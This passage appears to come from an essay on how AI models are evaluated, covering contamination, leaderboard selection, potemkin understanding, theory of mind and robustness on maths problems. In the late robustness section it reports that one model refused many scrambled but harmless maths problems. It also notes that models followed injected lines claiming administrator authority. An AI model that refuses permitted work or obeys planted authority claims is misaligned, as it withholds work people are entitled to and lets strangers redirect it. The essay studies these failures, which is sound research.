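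Chen, Yang and colleagues also disguised the software, changing its names and layout but not what it did. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 72.8% to 66.8%. New names had the largest effect, but names carry meaning, so a programmer who had never seen the software might also struggle if "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite". The team therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. The model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise.

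That is only about 19 tasks, so a loss in proportion to the earlier one would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps the model took is more informative, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, as one would expect if the model was already familiar with the older software. Familiarity seems to explain part of the scores, but all four models in the study kept at least about three-quarters of their successes under the disguise.

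OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement because it found less contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder, the instructions for one broken task specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

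These figures imply that the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since passing every sound task would have given it at most 70%. Some broken tasks accept incomplete repairs. On the others, a model might pass by guessing or remembering what the original programmers did. OpenAI gave the faulty tasks, not contamination, as its reason for withdrawing the recommendation, but its launch notes for GPT-5.5 had already mentioned "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes that note and proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including the results of checks for faulty tasks and leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

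Newer tests rely more on keeping tasks private. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new tasks and kept 76 of them private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, with partial credit, even though Pigott had selected the tasks to be hard for current models. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain that score.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can raise a published score without changing any model, by testing many versions and reporting only the best score. Suppose 27 versions of a chemistry model would each get 90% right in the long run, and the developer tests each on a different random set of 1,000 questions. By luck alone, the highest of the 27 scores will be nearly 92% on average.

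*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the study also found that the site showed visitors closed commercial models more often than open ones. This gave the closed models' developers more data on what visitors ask and prefer, which they could use to tune later models to the site.

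The organisers replied that any developer may test as many versions as it likes, and that the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. They also defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that people like best. New votes on the released model would remove the effect of luck. The chosen version would keep any real advantage in popularity, which is fair on a site that measures popularity. But voters may prefer a longer or more confident answer, so a model can climb the ranking without getting better at chemistry.

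### When does a pattern stop being a shortcut?

People also memorise and use cues. Students practise on old exam papers, and experienced doctors recognise many illnesses at a glance. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. If habits like these don't prevent people from understanding a subject, it seems unfair to count them against a model.

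The objection is right that using a cue doesn't show a lack of understanding. Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what someone concludes from the score. EQUATION, the program that ignores air resistance, works well for objects falling in a vacuum but poorly for feathers falling in air. Word overlap might be good enough for sorting sentences like those in MNLI. It becomes a shortcut when someone claims that a program relying on it understands sentences, because that claim also covers sentences in which word order matters.

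It also matters why the pattern holds. The copyright tag appeared with horses because of how someone had collected the pictures, but horses naturally have manes, so a mane is much more likely to be a useful cue in other pictures. Even real patterns have exceptions. McCoy and colleagues mention a network that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, presumably because guitars in its training pictures usually appeared with people.

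People can often set a cue aside when something doesn't fit. Someone who rereads the sentence about Jerry can see that it leaves out what he played. A tester can look for the same flexibility in a model by removing the familiar cue but keeping the information needed to answer correctly. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a fault in 37 steps when the software had its usual names. With the names disguised, it took 217 steps but found the same repair.

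## Why an exam for people may not test a machine

Even if a chemistry exam has no leaked questions and no shortcuts that anyone can find, a high score may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. This is because a model might misunderstand chemistry in ways that no student does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise.

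An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. It works for people because their misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner who knows the common mistakes needs only a few questions to catch them. If models make different mistakes, those questions may miss them.

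### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues define X as the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For haikus, X includes poems and possible definitions. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where 1 means that a string is valid under that interpretation and 0 means that it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, right or wrong, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have.

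A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings from X for which

if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who judges every string in the keystone set correctly must have the right concept. "Minimal" means that removing any string would break this guarantee.

To see how this works, suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem will do. A model has a stranger rule, and accepts any three-line poem whose middle line has fewer than eight syllables:

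| Poem | Correct rule | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | The model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-6-4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct rule reject it. The model also rejects it, but accepts the 4-6-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has it when f agrees with f* on a whole keystone set but f ≠ f*. Any string on which the two differ, such as the 4-6-4 poem, is a potemkin.

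The 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 poems together form another keystone set, which would have exposed this model's mistake. But a model that followed a different strange rule could pass it, and an examiner who knows only human mistakes has no reason to prefer either set.

Formally, keystone sets are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, but this condition is stricter than necessary. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way that people don't, and the exam would still work as long as the misunderstanding led to a wrong answer. The extra assumption is needed when someone uses the exam to predict how the model will do on other tasks, but not when they predict how it will do on similar questions.

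### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, the team used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct.

After a model defined a concept correctly, it attempted three kinds of task. In classification, it judged whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, it wrote a new example that had to meet extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, such as by completing a partial haiku. GPT-4o's failed ABAB rhyme comes from this work.

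The published failure rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but they are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. The generation and editing rates were not doubled, though at least one critic has mistakenly halved them too, to 20%. The detailed results confirm this, because Gemini 2.0's failure rate at generating game-theory examples was 1.00, with a standard error of zero. If that rate had been doubled, only half of its answers would have been wrong, and the standard error would have been large.

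The 40% failure rate for generation is an average, and the rate varied widely by subject. Across the seven models, it averaged about 71% in game theory but only 16% for psychological biases. Some of the game-theory tasks were demanding. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong.

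A model might fail because it has a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, or because it has no settled idea at all. To tell these apart, the team asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own answers in separate conversations and asked whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of its answers, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason in steps, did so on fewer than 2%. The average was 11%. (The published scores are also double these rates.) A model that writes a slant rhyme and then answers that it isn't one has labeled the same string both 1 and 0. No single function f describes such a model, so the formal definition of potemkin understanding doesn't strictly apply to it.

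Another test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, produced a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded both versions. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini, despite its consistency in the earlier test. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in answering and grading. But it is a lower bound only if every slip counts as a misunderstanding, including when a model tries to write a wrong answer and accidentally writes a right one.

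### Would people do better?

Nobody gave these tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues present selected failures that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Yet students often recite definitions they can't apply, and the team accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have used it a few times. The team therefore simulated a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This suggests that an easy keystone doesn't explain most of the failures, but the simulation can't replace testing people.

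Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples of psychological biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism (assuming other people's motives are more selfish than one's own), and the majority view became the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with these labels 41% of the time, but it misclassified only 9% of the game-theory examples, where the right answer follows from a definition. Unclear labels probably explain part of that difference, but they can't explain all the errors, because the seven models misclassified about 21% of the game-theory examples on average.

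These objections don't refute the formal argument, which claims only that exams for people can miss models' misunderstandings if models misunderstand in ways that people don't. In the experiment, these seven models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly, which is a good reason not to treat a model's definition as strong evidence of understanding. The experiment doesn't establish that people fail much less often.

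*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by Melanie Mitchell based on a December 2025 talk, describes her group's experiments comparing people and AI models on ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The group also asked solvers to state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for three leading models of the time. On one puzzle, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations but happened to produce the right grid. A right answer is therefore imperfect evidence of the right idea even in people, but in these experiments models gave a wrong or unintended rule alongside a right answer about three times as often.

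### Knowing what someone believes, and using it

The newest models in the potemkin experiment date from early 2025 and are now old. Later work has found a similar gap in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, and a later version of the study added results for GPT-5. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models then answer three questions, each with two options. They are asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

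| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would get 50% on each question, so GPT-5's 40.0% on the last one points to a systematic mistake, apparently blaming people like Mary for ignoring something they couldn't have known. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions, which gives the contrast with people some support, at least in this case.

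Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question often helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% in predicting what the character would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. Claude's knowledge of what people can know seems to have had weak *hold* over its answers, in Queloz and Beckmann's terms. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging reasonableness rose only to 42.2%. Asking models to think step by step was generally less effective. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o reasoned at length that her neighbour would keep away for safety, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

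Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ask whether models like these lack an ability or fail to use one they have. They tested three small open models on SimpleToM and found that the models were 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points more accurate at identifying what someone knows than at using that information. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge, 28.9% about behaviour and 26.2% about reasonableness. Taken alone, its overall score of 51.5% would suggest that it was guessing throughout.

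A reminder raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and adding a little training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%. Just showing the model a solved example raised it to 66.0% but cut its accuracy on reasonableness to 14.0%. Ordinary testing had understated what the model could do with help. As Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the reminder or the example may supply part of the reasoning.

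The gap isn't universal either. On a benchmark about beliefs that change over time, one of the three models did 7.3 points *better* on the questions that required using what it had identified. Saxena and colleagues also leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models. The pattern also isn't unique to machines, though it may be much more common in them. The paper mentions that people with certain clinical profiles can identify what others believe but fail to use that to predict what those others will do.

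Similar failures occur outside theory of mind. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) uses simply worded questions that require a model to recall a complete set of facts and then reason about the set. The models did poorly, and missing knowledge alone couldn't explain why.

### How psychologists test unfamiliar minds

Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that their subjects think like adult humans. In her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell argues that AI researchers should adapt these psychologists' methods. She sets out six principles, which she also published in an *AI Magazine* article that year. She asks researchers to beware of their own tendency to see human traits everywhere, to run control experiments to test other explanations, and to vary the test items. She also wants them to investigate how a subject reaches its answers, to separate competence from performance, and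 to study errors and publish negative results.

Control experiments matter most to her, and her main example is a study of infants. In 2007, researchers showed babies a wooden shape with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either puppet, nearly all chose the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber in the original study bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom after being hindered instead, babies preferred the hinderer. When it bounced in both scenes, babies showed no preference.

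The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell values the long exchange more than its result, because each side looked for another way to explain what the babies did. A researcher could apply the same method to definitions by asking how a model could define "slant rhyme" without understanding it. Its training data contains many definitions of the term, so a control might use an invented concept and test whether the model can still explain and apply it.

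Such exchanges can take years (this one lasted 17), and developers now replace their models within months. But this pace is a weak excuse for leaving out the controls, because researchers can run thousands of trials on a model in a day and test an unchanged copy again later, which no one can do with a baby.

Developmental psychology also has examples of both kinds of misleading result. Many young children learn to count before they have any idea that numbers represent quantities, so their counting makes them seem to understand more than they do. In the other direction, Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements to get it.

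### Human-centred bias in both directions

It is a mistake to credit a model with human abilities merely because it does well on a human test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn of the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without a good reason. One of the two forms they describe, "auxiliary oversight", is forgetting that a model can fail a task despite having the competence for it.

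For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

Comparisons can also mislead when people and models are tested under different conditions. One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

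The other form is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be real competence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if its procedure works for numbers of any size, even if no person uses that procedure. Retrieving memorised sums from a table, as in LOOK-UP, would not qualify. Competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, and potemkins give reason to doubt both. A model whose haiku rule fails on 4-6-4 poems is wrong about haikus, whether or not a person could hold that rule.

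Comparisons between people and models can also overlook people's own mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. For example, a researcher might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing human errors as slips. The potemkin experiment is open to this objection because it assumes, without a human baseline, that people who can define a concept can also use it.

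Human abilities can still guide the testing of AI systems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a team from Google DeepMind, propose measuring progress towards general AI by comparing systems with people on a range of cognitive abilities. Millière and Rathkopf also think that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. A tester who looks only for human abilities and mistakes could overlook kinds of competence and misunderstanding that people don't have.

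## Robustness: the same problem in another form

A tester who doesn't know what mistakes a model makes can still look for them by changing a problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem about a boy, Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

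The answer should still be 190 if someone renames Oliver, rewords the story or mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Robustness means getting the right answer despite changes like these, which shouldn't affect it. But if Oliver gives five kiwis away, the answer should become 185, so a model also has to be sensitive to changes that matter. A program can meet either requirement alone without understanding the problem. Suppose one program answers 190 to everything, and another works out 190 and then subtracts any extra number it finds in the text:

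| Change to the problem | Right answer | Always 190 | Subtracts extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver becomes Amina | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Five kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 190 | 185 |
| Oliver gives five kiwis away | 185 | 190 | 185 |

The program that always answers 190 ignores the problem, yet it would score 100% on any number of harmless rewordings. The other program gets the last row right only because it would subtract the five whatever Oliver did with them.

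### Building the variants

The easiest way to make variants is with a template. The tester replaces the names and numbers in a problem with blanks and sets rules for filling them, for instance that the answer must be a whole number. A computer can then produce as many versions as needed, all solved by the same method even when new numbers change the answer.

Paraphrases vary the wording more freely. Language models often write them, so each one needs to be checked to make sure it is still the same problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used another language model for this check, which is practical for thousands of items but can let mistakes through.

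In a multiple-choice test, the tester can also reorder the options. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the chemistry questions and picks B for the rest. If the tester asks each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, the model will average 62.5%. It will get 50% of the questions right in all four orders, which is the share it knows.

Contrast sets test sensitivity through small edits that change the right answer, such as having Oliver give five kiwis away. People who know the subject usually write these edits. This takes more work than paraphrasing because someone has to determine the new answer.

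Testers can also search for adversarial edits, which are changes chosen because they make a model fail. These edits are good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them will overstate how often ordinary rewording makes a model fail.

### Scoring consistency

Suppose a tester writes each of 1,000 chemistry problems in five forms, and a model scores 90% on every form. If it fails the same 100 problems each time, it solves 900 problems in all five forms. If its errors on the five forms are independent, it solves only about 590 (0.9⁵, or 59%) in all five. The number could be as low as 500 if the model never failed the same problem twice. The expected score on a test that uses only one form of each problem is 90% in all these cases. The difference between them matters when judging whether the model's answers depend on the chemistry or on the wording.

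The tester also needs to ask the original question several times, because most models generate text partly at random. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would get five right in a row only 59% of the time, even if the wording stayed the same. Only inconsistency beyond this level is evidence that the wording matters.

Other scoring rules use the worst result. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) considers only problems that a model always solves in their original form, then tests it on seven kinds of altered version, including ones with typing errors, new names or distracting facts. If accuracy falls by at most 0.10 on the worst kind, the model counts as robust on that problem. If it falls by 0.25 or more, its success counts as "spurious". This rule can reveal a weakness that an average over the seven kinds would dilute, but chance errors can also lower the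 worst result. If a model had a 95% chance of solving every altered version and a tester tried each kind ten times, the model would count as robust on only about 53% of the problems.

Golsefid grades the changes by severity, from level 1 to level 5, and records a model's "Collapse Point", the first level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. For a model that starts at 95%, the threshold is 76%. Setting the threshold relative to each model's original score makes it possible to compare strong and weak models.

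### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 problems. They also made a version called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains an extra clause that seems relevant but isn't, like the one about small kiwis. Five of the models scored as follows:

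| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did worse with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names. The irrelevant clause lowered them far more. Even o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason in steps, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most of the retested models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

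The drops with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that each model's original score is based on only 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that range. They found a statistically significant change for only four of the 25 models, of which three did worse and one did better.

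Two of those four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error in the published table. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-trained counterparts, although the scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points.

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they could not account for the template each new version shares with an original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and used a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. They found a significant change in eight of the models.

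The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers. One template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original problem, which has 62 toys. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that on this template the larger numbers alone would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole dataset. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Another model, Phi-2, stopped losing accuracy when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Only two of the eight seemed to be simply repeating learned patterns. All 20 models were fairly small, so these results may not apply to larger ones.

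Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they view reasoning differently. They think someone who truly understands a problem should solve it again when only the names change, so any variation between such versions counts against understanding, whether or not the average falls significantly. They have a point, since consistency on each problem is more informative than the average. But their standard requires near-perfect consistency, and Ivanova and colleagues note that people also miscopy numbers and forget to carry digits. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe such slips are extremely rare on problems this easy, but they didn't test any people.

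The effect of the irrelevant clause survived these criticisms. Ivanova and colleagues found that it was statistically significant for all 25 models.

### Was the extra clause irrelevant?

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The initial results showed almost the same drop as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

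One rejected clause, placed after a price, read "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". A solver might reasonably wonder which price to use. School problems also rarely include a number for no reason, so when a model tries to use every number, that may be a sensible guess about what the questioner wants.

The version of GPT-4o tested in the post was already available in 2024, and it too had no significant drop on the checked clauses. Improvement in models since 2024, which the post presents its result as a sign of, can't explain that. Either many of the original clauses were ambiguous, or the check removed the ones that cause the drop.

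The second possibility is a serious weakness because a language model did the checking. If GPT-5.5 tends to use irrelevant numbers, it might have labelled a misleading clause ambiguous and removed it, leaving only clauses that fool no model. A second checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and there was still no significant drop. That reduces the concern, but the second checker was also a language model. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the 2024 study. The kiwi problem wasn't ambiguous, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off Liam's bill because prices had been lower last year, although the question was how much he should pay *now*.

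Another way to find out why a misleading clause causes errors is to compare it with filler. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) replaced each misleading clause with filler of the same length that contained the same number but gave no reason to calculate with it. This filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they wrote out their reasoning, while the misleading clauses lowered it by about 10 points in both cases. Filler without a number had no detectable effect, so the extra length did not cause the errors. A stray number caused some errors, and a clause that seemed to call for a calculation caused more.

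Designers can also make irrelevant facts harder to spot without making them ambiguous. The distractors in *DAGGER* (2026), a study of Bangla mathematics problems, include facts about the right kind of object but the wrong person. In the kiwi problem, such a fact might be that Oliver's sister picked 30 kiwis. A model can't dismiss this as off topic, as it could a sentence about the weather, but a careful reader would know to leave it out.

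### Have the drops shrunk?

Recent results suggest that the best models now cope well with most harmless changes, at least in mathematics. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics exam, in 13 reversible ways. For example, they reversed the letters of every word or wrote the text in a zigzag, and they always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. The five models with downloadable weights did much worse, and one lost 54% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored badly, but largely because it refused to answer many of the scrambled problems, so its score is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

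The scrambling also adds work that Golikov and colleagues consider trivial for a person with pen and paper. A model has to use part of its limited output to decode the text, and they counted answers cut off by the limit as wrong. They therefore also gave models several unscrambled problems to solve in a row and scored only the last one. The downloadable models again did worse than on a single problem, so their own long reasoning seems to cause some of their errors, whether or not the text has been altered.

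Golsefid found similar results for milder changes. She expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 altered versions and tested four models. The two strongest, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording, typing errors and new formatting well. But accuracy fell sharply for all four when the text contained conflicting instructions, such as a line claiming to come from an administrator. That may reflect a tendency to follow apparent authority more than a weakness in arithmetic.

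Some models from 2024 and 2025 were less robust. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even when it reasoned step by step. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when school problems in Bangla contained two irrelevant facts. Models also became worse at repairing familiar software when it was disguised, though partly because they had already been exposed to the original test.

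Models do less well when the answer *should* change. Golsefid made some problems unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. The four models usually pointed out when essential information was missing, but they all did poorly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, and tended to calculate an answer anyway. A test that only reworded problems without changing their answers would have missed this failure.

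### Steadier, but not always more sensitive

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) looked at both requirements in stories about what people believe. Whether or not it could reason at length before answering, Claude passed classic false-belief tests like the Sally–Anne task, where Sally doesn't know that Anne has moved her marble.

The team then wrote 14 altered stories, based on changes that had caused GPT-3 to fail. On ten of them, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. Its mistakes without reasoning were often unstable. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, but corrected itself when the testers asked why.

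On the other four stories, GPT-5 was the only one of the five model configurations to earn any credit, and it got half marks on two of them. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, he can see the flower because it isn't inside anything. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest.

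De Haan and colleagues think that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. That may be part of it, but Claude's mention of a classic task suggests that it recognised a familiar plot and stopped checking the details. A tester could compare the two explanations by adding to the story that the flower is in plain view. If Claude then answered correctly, its original error probably came from failing to picture the scene. If it still said that Adu would go to the chest, the familiar plot would be the more likely cause.

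Their main conclusion is that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them new ways of thinking about minds. The improvement is clear, but 14 stories can't show where it comes from. They say a better test would compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, giving both many attempts. If the original model found each right answer in at least some of its attempts, the further training would mainly have made it more reliable.

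Benchmark results that they reproduce from an earlier study show why both kinds of story are necessary. In ParaphrasedToMi, some characters have a false belief about where an object is and others have a true one:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
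| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs and much worse on those about true ones. It seems to have treated the character as mistaken more and more often. A test of only false beliefs would have shown great progress, while the average score hardly changed. OpenAI's o1 instead improved on true beliefs with more reasoning, though only from 37% to 49%.

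### When a failure counts against a model

A drop in accuracy shows that some change affected the answers, but the change may have made the problem harder for anyone. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, gives instructions for writing a distracting document that "makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer". A model that fails such a problem may understand the mathematics but have more material to sort through. Researchers can control for this, as in the filler experiment, by adding the same amount of material without the suspected cause and measuring how much of the drop remains.

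The original wording may also have been unusually easy. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark normally includes only one of the many natural ways to phrase each question. They suggest defining a model's ability as its average score over all of these phrasings. On this view, if a model's score falls from 90% to 85% when the questions are reworded, 85% may be the better estimate of its ability. This is especially likely if the tester selected problems the model had already solved, since some of those successes will have been luck.

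Wording can mislead people too, and a child might well subtract the small kiwis, so researchers should give people the same variants before claiming that a failure reveals something peculiar to machines. But a failure that people share can still do harm. A nurse who uses a model to calculate doses needs to know whether an irrelevant number in a patient's notes will change the result, even if that number would also mislead some of her colleagues.

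If a model fails after fair edits of this kind, its right answer to the original problem was weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed. The model may still have the relevant ability but use it unreliably, as Claude did with Jake's box. Asking the model to explain its answer, or telling it that some facts may be irrelevant, can help distinguish unreliable use from a lack of ability.

### When a pass is not enough

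Passing a robustness test rules out explanations that depend on whatever the tester changed. A model that solves the kiwi problem under 50 sets of names and numbers isn't reciting a stored answer. But it could still have learned a fixed recipe for problems with this structure, because every version from the template needs the same steps. Passing is much stronger evidence if the model also solves a contrast set, where a change such as Oliver giving five kiwis away alters the steps needed.

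A system can also be robustly wrong. The model that mistakes 4-6-4 poems for haikus will give the same answer when the poem's subject or the named poet changes. Testing it on a single 4-6-4 poem will reveal the mistake, which no rewording of questions about 5-7-5 and 5-8-5 poems can do.

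## Generalisation: success on new material and new rules

Robustness tests keep a problem the same and change how it looks. Generalisation tests use material that differs from what the model trained on, and it can differ in several ways. Suppose a model learned to add from two-digit sums in school textbooks:

| What is new | Example | What success helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Another problem of the same kind | A two-digit sum missing from the textbooks | Recall of that sum |
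| Another source | A sum in a shopkeeper's accounts | Reliance on how textbooks present sums |
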